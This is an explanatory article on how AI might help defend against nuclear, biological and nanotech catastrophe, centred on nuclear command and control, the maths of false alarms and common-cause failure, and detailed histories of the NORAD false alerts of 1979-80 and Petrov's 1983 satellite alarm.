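# Using AI to design defences against nuclear, biological and nanotechnological catastrophe

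## What it takes to secure a dangerous technology, and where AI could help

Some technologies could kill millions of people through a single mistake or malicious act. Since the 1980s, engineers, military planners and researchers have proposed using artificial intelligence (AI) to help prevent such disasters. Proposed uses include writing software for weapons-control computers, reading radar data, screening orders for custom-made DNA and briefing a president during a crisis. Whether AI makes people safer in these roles depends on how each safeguard can fail and whether people can catch the AI's mistakes in time.

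### The threats

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026 (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on ballistic missiles at high alert. The United States and Russia own almost 86% of the total, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*. Governments might use the weapons deliberately, but an accident, a false warning or an officer acting without orders could also lead to a launch.

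Engineered pathogens are viruses, bacteria or other disease agents whose genetic material someone has altered or built from scratch. Laboratories routinely modify microbes, and some have assembled whole viruses from synthetic DNA, but there is no public record of a pandemic that began with the deliberate release of an engineered pathogen. The means of causing such a pandemic are harder to control than a nuclear arsenal because the equipment and knowledge are spread across universities, companies and hospitals.

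Self-replicating nanomachines are hypothetical machines of roughly molecular size that would build copies of themselves from the material around them. People fear that the copying would run out of control or that someone would turn it into a weapon. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea widely known in 1986. Living cells show that very small things can copy themselves, but nobody has built an artificial machine of the kind Drexler described, so any defence against one is also hypothetical for now.

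### Always and never

Command and control consists of the people, procedures, computers and communications through which leaders direct weapons and prevent their unauthorised use. For nuclear weapons it is usually called NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite an estimate that the American version has more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They quote the general then in charge of US nuclear forces, who described the system's job as knowing when to shoot, knowing that the order is authentic and knowing when to stop.

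Securing a nuclear weapon means meeting two demands set out in the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. The weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and it must never detonate in any other circumstances. The Department of Energy's *Use Control* definition contains slightly weaker versions of these demands. It covers devices that allow timely authorised use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorised detonation, so a lock that only delays detonation still qualifies.

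Specialists speak of an "always/never dilemma" because measures that serve one demand tend to hurt the other. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) gives two examples. Authorising lower-level commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons speeds up the response to an attack, but removes layers of approval that might have stopped an unwanted launch. Tight central oversight guards against unwanted use but slows the response, making it easier for an enemy to destroy the weapons or kill the leaders first.

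The United States tried the first course in 1957, when President Eisenhower approved instructions under which the armed forces could use nuclear weapons if there was no time to reach the President. Feaver and Geers explain the problem with such arrangements in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. They are meant for cases in which an attack has cut all contact with the political leadership, so the commander must already have everything a valid launch order requires, including any unlocking code. But the same commander could then issue an invalid order, and nobody further down the chain could tell the difference. Coded locks have the opposite weakness, because the weapons cannot be used if the people who hold the codes die in the first minutes of a war.

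States differ in when they give military units the ability to fire nuclear weapons. Arceneaux finds that Russia and North Korea do so early in a crisis, whereas China waits. Waiting lowers the risk of an unauthorised launch but raises the risk of losing the weapons to a first strike.

Better engineering can sometimes ease the conflict. A communications link that survived any attack would let leaders keep the codes to themselves and still get an order through. Feaver and Geers judge that networks able to withstand every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if possible at all, while delegating authority in advance costs essentially nothing. AI could change that calculation if it made robust systems much cheaper to design.

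### False alarms and missed attacks

Leaders who fear losing their weapons may plan to launch on warning, which means retaliating before any warhead has landed. They then depend on an early-warning system, the satellites, radars and computers meant to detect a missile attack in time to respond. Such a system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) write in *Prove It Before You Use It* that a president must therefore avoid both failing to respond to a real attack and ordering a strike that cannot be called back on a false warning.

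Engineers can trade missed launches against false alarms by moving the threshold at which a reading counts as a missile. A lower threshold catches fainter launches but also more harmless flashes and echoes. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA face a milder version of this choice when they screen orders and customers. Stricter checks stop more dangerous orders but also turn away more honest researchers.

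How seriously to take an alarm is a question for Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

The left-hand side is the probability that an attack is under way, given that an alarm has sounded. P(alarm) covers both real and false alarms. For rare events, yearly rates are simplest to use, and the probability is then the number of real alarms per year divided by the total.

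To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose real attacks come at a rate of 0.001 a year, the sensor detects every one of them, and false alarms come at 0.1 a year. Over 10,000 years there would be 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so an alarm has a chance of 10 in 1,010, or about 1%, of being real. If engineers cut false alarms tenfold, to 0.01 a year, the chance rises only to 10 in 110, or about 9%, because false alarms are still ten times as common as attacks.

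Historical rates of first-stage alarms were far higher than this. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses figures from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which runs the warning centre for the United States and Canada. Between 1977 and 1983, which included the serious false warnings of 1979 and 1980, NORAD staff held between 43 and 255 conferences a year about possible attacks indicated by one sensor system. Conferences at the next level, which normally required a second sensor system to confirm the first, took place twice in some years and not at all in others. No conference at the highest level, which brings in the President, is known to have taken place. At the invented attack rate of 0.001 a year, fewer than one in 40,000 first-stage reports from those years would have been real.

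Nobody knows the true attack rate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of how to treat warning signals, notes that such probabilities may rest on little evidence and so be "fuzzy". In Barrett and colleagues' model, for example, the 90% range for the yearly chance that the United States or Russia launches on a mistaken warning runs from 0.0002 to 0.07, a 350-fold spread. An officer in the middle of an alert could not get a trustworthy percentage from Bayes' rule, which is more useful beforehand for comparing one design with another.

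### Two sensors and the faults they share

Adding a different kind of sensor helps much more than improving the existing one. In the earlier invented example, a satellite produces 0.1 false alarms a year. If a radar must now confirm each alarm, and it errs independently of the satellite and wrongly confirms one in every 1,000 false alarms, then only one false alarm gets through in 10,000 years, alongside the 10 real ones. An alarm from both sensors is about 91% likely to be real.

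That figure holds only if the two sensors err independently. Suppose that one false alarm in ten has a cause that misleads both, such as a fault in a computer that handles data from each. About 100 false alarms would then appear on both sensors, and the chance that a joint alarm is real would fall back to about 9%. Even a radar that never erred by itself would leave the chance at 9%, so buying a better one would waste money. If only one false alarm in a hundred had a shared cause, the chance would rise to about 48%.

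Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or misleads several safeguards that people thought were independent. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the international dictionary of electrical engineering, notes that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) counts them among the significant reasons why reactor safety systems are unavailable. After one component fails, plant operators often try to show that its twin was never at risk, by testing the twin successfully or by pointing to differences in its parts. The NRC does not accept this as proof, since the underlying cause may be a poor maintenance process that affects both.

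Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack also weakens the "always" side, because real attacks are more likely to be missed. If each sensor independently misses one attack in ten, requiring reports from both will miss 19 attacks in 100, compared with one in 100 if either report is enough. Confirmation also takes time. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler distinguish a strict policy, launch under attack, which requires reports from both satellites and radars, from a looser one that requires only one of the two, for which they reserve the name launch on warning. Their best guess, in the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), is that American leaders would have about 20 minutes to decide under the looser policy, and about 15 under the strict one, if the missiles came from another continent. If the missiles came from a nearby submarine, leaders would have about three minutes under the looser policy and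 effectively none under the strict one. Marsh's US Navy thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, found accidental war "not very probable" under the strict policy and significantly more likely under the looser one.

In a crisis, the protection of a second sensor can disappear. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellites and radars, and any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. Once intelligence officers expected an attack, a false alarm from a single sensor was therefore enough. Counting intelligence this way is partly sound, because if tension makes an attack a hundred times more likely, Bayes' rule does make an alarm more believable. But tension cannot filter out a faulty chip or a misread flash the way a working radar can.

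Some remedies require no new technology. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the median yearly chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 0.009 to 0.003 if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each could believe that the other had done so. The risk would fall because officers would have extra minutes to identify a false alarm.

### Designer, component, adviser

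People can give AI very different jobs in systems like these, and the jobs differ in when anyone can check the result.

An AI that works as a designer produces something for later use, such as a program, a circuit, a screening method or a candidate vaccine. People can spend months examining its output before anything depends on it, and can throw it away. For software, the most demanding check is formal verification, a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets its specification. The specification states exactly what the program must and must not do. Engineers have proved this for some real software. In a missile-warning centre, a specification might require that no alert goes out until two named sensor systems have reported. It could not usefully require that the missile be real, because that is a fact about the world outside the program. Nor would a proof correct a specification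 that left out something important.

An AI that works as a component runs inside the finished system, sorting radar echoes or flagging suspicious DNA orders. Testers can measure its error rate in advance, but operators must check each new output against other evidence as it appears. Saltini and colleagues expect AI in American early warning to combine data from many sensors and reduce false alarms. Falcone and colleagues are more worried, because missile launches are rare and developers would have to train such a component largely on simulations, which depend on possibly mistaken intelligence about foreign missiles. A component trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

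They also describe how operators could come to trust it too much. On almost every day it operates, the correct output is "no attack". A component that always gave that output would have a nearly perfect record but would be useless. Operators who see years of correct outputs and no longer see the raw radar data may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

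When an AI acts as an adviser, the people who must decide may have only minutes to check its assessment or recommendation. Under the American plan that Falcone and colleagues describe, land-based missiles must be able to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. The launch sequence takes at least five minutes, which leaves at most 25 for detection, assessment, the call to the President and the decision. Faster analysis could leave more of that time for human thought, which is a good reason to use AI advice, but it would not give the President a way to check whether the advice was right. Falcone and colleagues would rather change the deadline, through a policy that lets the President order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proves false.

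The obvious safeguard for an AI used as a component or an adviser is a second AI to check it, but this is vulnerable to common-cause failure because both may make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many language models, the kind of AI that produces text, and found that they often gave the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so improving accuracy may not make their errors more independent.

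Having models vote does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted. Legal questions differ greatly from radar tracks, and neither study tested a warning system. Still, a military that bought AI from several companies so the systems could check each other would have to measure how often they fail together before counting them as more than one safeguard.

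## The false missile warnings at NORAD in 1979 and 1980

On 5 October 1960 a new early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack on the United States with a certainty of 99.9%. The radar had detected the rising Moon. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) points out that something large really was coming over the horizon where Soviet missiles would have appeared. The system's designers had not considered that the Moon would send back an echo. Accounts differ on whether the officers on duty stayed calm or came close to panic. In a television reconstruction that *Time* magazine reviewed, NORAD's computers showed no launch point for the objects and predicted no impact points, and after some minutes the commander decided that this was not an attack. Scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks.

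That alarm began with a sensor. During the 1970s, NORAD linked its sensors through a network of computers, which could then generate false warnings of an attack by themselves.

### From sensor to command post

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the later alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes a network that detected missiles in two physically different ways. Satellites picked up the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Four command posts used the data: NORAD's own, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland.

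The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which scanned for missiles launched from submarines, sent their data straight to all four posts. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the readings and sent on the results. When warned of a submarine attack, officers at SAC or the Pentagon could therefore compare the sensors' own signals on one display with NORAD's messages on another.

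NORAD did its part of the missile-warning work on a computer system called 427M. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office (GAO) audit for Congress, 427M had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. GAO considered the communications segment the most critical part because everything entering or leaving the system passed through it. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which handled real-time data poorly. NORAD had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements because the machines lacked the capacity.

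Officers regularly dealt with odd readings. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine "missile display conferences", the lowest level of formal consultation, and another 78 conferences about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69. Hart and Goldwater trace all 3,703 routine conferences to something physical that a sensor had detected, or to a change in how the sensors were arranged. Faulty computers and communications equipment also sent false data, perhaps two or three times a year, but NORAD kept no record of these cases before June 1980.

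Only four events in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up, which brings in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In October 1979 a radar detected a rocket body falling out of orbit and generated a false launch report. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. The other two alarms, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, came from inside NORAD's computers.

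### 9 November 1979

NORAD was testing its 427M computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack when the simulated data reached the live warning display. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The same picture appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) notes that the display matched an all-out attack, and that its appearance in several places made a local glitch seem unlikely. But all the screens were showing data from NORAD, so their agreement was very weak evidence of a real attack.

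Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained in a memorandum to President Carter how officers recognised the false alarm. The White House aide William Odom forwarded it with a note of his own (Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the sensors did not support the display. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a slightly longer time of eight minutes, from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

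By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which the President could direct a nuclear war. Neither the President nor Brown was on board. Sources disagree about whether the nuclear forces raised their alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown's account is the better evidence because he wrote it in secret and within two weeks of the event, although he also had reason to defend his department.

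Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the computer by mistake, and many later accounts repeat the story. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects it and explains that the data came from test software already running on the 427M computers. Nobody could explain how the data had reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the precise failure. In March 1980 the commander was still unsure whether the cause had been human error, computer error or both.

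Before the incident, NORAD officers had recognised the danger of testing on a live system and asked for a separate test computer, but their superiors refused for lack of funds.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter in a message forwarded by the Secretary of State (Vance (1979)). Brezhnev wrote that there should be no errors in such matters, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". Reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown about the warning at the time also troubled him. Senator Hart raised the same point with NORAD, whose officers replied that almost from the start they had thought the alarm was very probably false. Marshal Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, took Brezhnev's concern more seriously than the US government did in its official reply. He told colleagues that such alarms were not rare and that the complacency about them was disturbing.

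### The disputed 3 a.m. call

Robert Gates, a White House staff member in those years and later Secretary of Defense, wrote in a 1996 memoir that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Odom then called back to say the number was 2,200. According to Gates, Brzezinski was one minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed the false warning on exercise tapes, which suggests that it happened in November 1979, and the National Security Archive gave that date in 2012.

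Other accounts date the call to 3 June 1980. Two versions of one article, published weeks apart, give different dates. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), published by Inter Press Service, places the call on 9 November 1979, while Kimball's December version for the Arms Control Association (2019) places it in June 1980.

The June date fits better. The alarm on 3 June began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and lasted about 32 minutes, so officials were on the telephone just before three. The false counts that night included 200, 220 and 2,020, which are closer to Gates's figures than the 1,400 of November. Odom also wrote that day that he had monitored the conference call overnight and found it "eerie". However, the recollection may combine several nights. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the Pentagon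 had also woken Odom at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 because of the falling rocket body.

The date of Gates's story affects how serious the June alarm looks. Brown assured Carter that the right people in the command posts had recognised the alarm as false within two or three minutes. If the events Gates described happened that night, the President's closest security adviser went on believing in an all-out attack for some time afterwards.

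### 3 and 6 June 1980

SAC's display first showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The SAC officers' orders did not allow them to wait for an explanation. In less than two minutes they sent the alert crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines, because aircraft still on the ground would be lost if the attack were real.

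The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown described the rest of the sequence to Carter. Six minutes after the first warning, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly tracked by the radars that watched for attacks from Soviet territory. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and then 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had already landed according to the display.

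Officers at every post soon concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different things. The duty officer at the Pentagon nevertheless called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standing procedures, the conference triggered the launch of the Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. At Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, the President's airborne command post had already taxied into position, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown.

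The trouble came from a message that NORAD sent continuously to the other posts so that they could tell whether the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A small computer assembled the message, and one of its chips, which cost 46 cents, began randomly changing some of the zeros to twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's own screen never showed the false numbers because it received its data by another route. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to the other posts.

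To find the faulty part, NORAD returned its computers to the configuration of 3 June and tried to reproduce the error. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) records that technicians had first installed a software trap to catch it. On the afternoon of 6 June the error returned and the trap failed to stop it. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and the crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines again. NORAD's officers said at once that they had no confidence in the data, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. GAO counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but Odom's White House note from the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts it below that level.

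NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. In July Brown told Carter that engineers had not been able to make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Several laboratories examined the chip for tarnish and ruled that out as the cause. Ford Aerospace, one of the contractors, still concluded that the chip was to blame. An intermittent fault would explain why the error recurred in the working system on 6 June but not in later tests, though this explanation rests partly on ruling out other causes.

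### Missing checks and expensive repairs

Hart and Goldwater blamed government purchasing rules for much of NORAD's outdated equipment. Upgrading a warning system typically took five to seven years, by which time the computers were usually obsolete. The senators wanted an exemption from the rules. GAO disagreed, finding no link between the rules and either the false alarms or the long delays to 427M. It attributed the delays to the order to use standard computers and to scattered management, with eight contractors answering to four Air Force offices. It blamed the false alarms on faulty operating procedures and too few software checks on outgoing warnings.

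In response, NORAD added programs to confirm that each outgoing message matched the incoming data, and a screen showing what the other posts were receiving. It also changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews on any indication of attack, but now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' first in most cases. A separate test facility, which cost $16 million, opened in September 1980.

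In testimony to Congress five years later, Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, put the cost of fixing the chip and the testing problem at over $16 million (Bowsher, 1985, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). False events were still occurring. The command posts' computers also processed data differently, so two of them could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had known about those differences since 1980 and had resolved about half of them.

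### How close the alarms came to a launch

Brown drafted answers to the public's questions for Carter in June 1980, in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980). He conceded that the automated parts of the system would sometimes mislead, but said that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable act. At the State Department, Bartholomew compared NORAD's computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct role in a decision to retaliate (*False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, 1980). Hart and Goldwater, who had no reason to protect the Pentagon, also denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war.

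The record supports their account of what happened. Each time, working sensors showed no attack, officers quickly noticed that this conflicted with the computers' warnings, and every precaution could be reversed. None of the alarms led to the highest level of warning conference. Bomber crews started their engines, but this was still far short of sending the bombers to their targets.

It is much less certain that the same safeguards would work in a real attack. In his private memorandum of 7 June, Brown called the situation "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one. The controllers had dealt well with erroneous data, but Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether they could have coped with a real attack that began with a burst of false data.

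In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used these incidents to compare two theories of accidents. High reliability theorists hold that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they have backups, train hard and learn from their mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in the 1980s that these measures are not enough for some systems. When a system's parts interact in complex ways, small faults combine in forms that nobody planned for. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that one event quickly sets off the next, people may be unable to stop the sequence. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because they follow from the system's design. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding parts that interact.

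NORAD's alarms illustrate that last point, because in each case a measure taken for the sake of reliability had an effect that its designers had not foreseen. The message that carried the false numbers on 3 June was meant to check that the lines were working. The conference that led to an aircraft being launched over the Pacific was meant to calm everyone down. The alarm of 6 June came from an attempt to repair the fault, and the one in November 1979 came from a test of the computers.

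The way the alarms ended fits the rival theory better. Independent sensors and trained officers worked as intended, and NORAD launched ten fighters in November but none in June. Sagan replies, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that the officers were also lucky in their circumstances. A Soviet missile test at the wrong moment, or a serious political crisis, could have made them more inclined to believe the warnings. A badly timed test is easy to imagine, because the Soviet Union had fired its four training missiles less than three months before the June alarms. Had it fired them during the alarms, satellites would have reported real launches alongside the false ones. Sagan also argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape to avoid facing deeper flaws in the organisation.

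The absence of a war does not settle the argument, since even Perrow's theory predicts that most years will pass without a catastrophe. But the incidents do undermine Brown's claim of "no chance". The fact that people caught the false alarms during two years of peacetime does not show that they would catch every one in a crisis. Bruce Blair described how, in a crisis, a single sensor and an intelligence warning could be enough for high confidence.

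In the autumn of 1979, according to the National Security Archive (2019), Odom argued that the warning systems were not good enough to justify launching missiles on their evidence. After the June alarms, Odom's *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* advised Brzezinski to build forces and communications that could survive a large attack, so that a president could respond later and not in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". This would make every kind of false alarm less dangerous, including kinds nobody has thought of.

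### What a better design tool could have caught

The June failure is the clearest case for better design tools, including AI. No tool could have kept a chip from wearing out, but a designer could have asked what the other command posts would see if any given chip failed. Software can answer this systematically by simulating a fault in each part in turn and checking whether a false warning gets through. Such a search of 427M's design should have found that a few wrong digits would make a line check look like an attack.

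The remedy was also well known. A sender can calculate a short check number from the contents of a message, and the receiver can repeat the calculation and reject the message if the results differ. NORAD added such a check, called a cyclic redundancy check, after the alarms. The check doesn't work if a faulty chip changes the digits before the sender calculates the number, because the two results will agree and the false message will pass. An automated review could have caught a check placed too late, too.

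To prevent the November 1979 failure, the design would have needed to meet the requirement that simulated data must never reach a live display. An AI tool could check every connection in the design against that requirement, provided that the design described all the connections that existed. Since nobody managed to reproduce the failure, it is hard to be sure that such a check would have found the connection responsible. Separate computers were the safer answer, and NORAD had already thought of them but lacked the money. A tool would therefore have helped mainly if it had made the separate system cheaper or the case for it more persuasive.

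The Moon is a different problem, because no specification could have covered something the designers had never considered. But the necessary knowledge existed, since US Army engineers had bounced radar signals off the Moon in 1946. An AI with broad knowledge of physics might have suggested the problem if asked to list everything that could return an echo to Thule. The list would have been useful even if most entries were wrong, because engineers would have had time to check each one.

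Design tools offer less help with inherently ambiguous readings. The rocket body of October 1979 and the Soviet training missiles of March 1980 were real objects whose tracks resembled an attack. GAO expected such errors to recur "because no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Someone has to judge those cases as they happen, as a Soviet officer had to in 1983 when satellites falsely detected American missiles.

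## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983, and machines built to judge or answer an attack

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that controlled the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and over the next few minutes they reported four more. The officer in charge was Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces.

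### Sunlight on high clouds

Soviet early-warning radars could detect warheads only after they had risen above the horizon, which gave leaders at most 15 minutes to decide what to do. The Oko satellites carried infrared sensors that could detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch. Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that the satellites might double the warning time.

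Clouds also reflect infrared sunlight, and these reflections could look like missiles. To prevent this, the designers had each satellite view the American missile fields at a grazing angle, along the edge of the Earth. Sunlight reflected from clouds then had to pass through a lot of air, which absorbed most of it before it reached the sensor.

On the night of the alarm, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American field of intercontinental missiles, lay on a straight line between the satellite and the Sun. Forden and colleagues think there were scattered clouds high above Malmstrom. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but at this shallow angle, close to the autumn equinox, they could act as mirrors and reflect concentrated sunlight at the sensor. Because the clouds were so high, there was also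 less air to absorb the light. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted five launches.

This reconstruction is presented as a guess, but it fits the little that is public about the official inquiry. Podvig writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that the investigators reportedly blamed software for misprocessing the signal in difficult lighting. As at NORAD, a precaution against false alarms had apparently helped to cause one, because the grazing angle that normally suppressed reflections made this reflection far brighter. The alignment was rare, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests it may not have occurred before in the system's short time in service.

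The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup. It viewed the missile fields from a very different direction, so the Sun could not dazzle both satellites at once.

### What Petrov reported

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but operators who looked at the satellite image could not see a launch. Petrov also believed that the United States would open a war with a massive strike, not five missiles. He knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. Although relations with the United States were very bad, a surprise attack still seemed unlikely to him.

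Accounts of the night usually add that the ground radars showed nothing, but this was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. If satellites give 30 minutes' warning and radars give 15, the radars will also show nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he had called his superiors after two minutes, when the radars could not yet have shown whether the attack was real.

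Podvig now believes that the computers automatically passed the alarm all the way to the General Staff, and that Petrov then reported to the next command centre that it was false. In the popular version, Petrov kept the warning to himself, so it never reached anyone who could order a launch. Forden and colleagues wrote that he "took no action", but thought the computers might have passed the alarm on automatically. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account, points out that Petrov's story changed between interviews over the years. In some he said he was forbidden to use what the operators saw on their monitors, while in others he said their failure to see a launch helped him decide. The same account quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, who says that the satellites were still on trial and were not yet part of the procedure for ordering a launch.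 Podvig, however, dates their formal acceptance into service to December 1982.

How close the alarm came to causing a war depends mostly on how Soviet leaders would have responded. According to Podvig, Soviet nuclear forces physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. The political and military leaders first had to send a "preliminary command" to open the channels that would carry the order. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before anyone could order a launch.

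Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but rejected it, because their radars gave too little time and they expected to have enough missiles left after an attack to strike back. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of the mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country that expects to be able to strike back after an attack is under much less pressure to fire quickly.

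Bruce Blair, by contrast, described the whole Soviet system in 1983 as geared to expect an attack and retaliate very quickly, and thought that the United States had never come closer to an accidental nuclear war. Podvig's view seems to have shifted. The article he wrote with Forden and Postol called the incident "all but disastrous", but by 2025 he considered the danger somewhat exaggerated.

The later view is more convincing because it takes into account the steps that a launch required. There were three command centres above Petrov's, and even if all of them had believed the warning, the leaders could have done no more than issue the preliminary command. Podvig cautions that hardly any documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are available. Writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he also concedes that nobody, including Petrov, has known what would have happened if Petrov had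 confirmed the alarm.

### Which of his reasons a program could have used

Several of Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false would have been easy to program, although people often cite him as proof that a human must stay in charge of nuclear weapons.

The simplest check is to count the missiles. The Soviet system already graded its alarms as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch, and a programmer could have added a rule to treat an alarm showing only a few missiles as probably false. Petrov's superiors had more or less given him that rule by telling him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive. But the rule is risky for a person or a program, because it would have given no protection against the false picture of 1,400 missiles on NORAD's screens in 1979, and it would lead either to dismiss a real attack by a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

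A program could also have waited for the radars, if its designers had worked out when the radars should show something. It could have used orbital mechanics to calculate when the Sun, a satellite and a missile field would line up, and marked any alarm at those times as doubtful. The designers did not include this check because they thought the grazing angle had solved the problem of sunlight. An AI reviewing the design might have found the exception if asked to look for geometries in which that precaution failed.

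In 1983, people inspected the satellite picture. Image-recognition software could attempt this now, but it would use the same sensor as the launch-detection program, so if both identified the flash as a missile, their agreement would be weak evidence of a launch. The check was useful that night because the operators' judgement differed from the computer's result.

Petrov's distrust of the new system is harder to program. Designers could have told a computer to give less weight to an unproven sensor, but the sensor's record was too short to calculate how much less. Petrov thought the military had rushed the satellites into service with flaws, and their developers were unlikely to write that assumption into the software.

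The hardest part is Petrov's belief that the United States was not about to attack. In Bayes' rule, this is P(attack), the probability of an attack before any alarm sounds, and no satellite could supply it. Petrov drew on a general understanding of politics and why governments go to war, and he could have been wrong.

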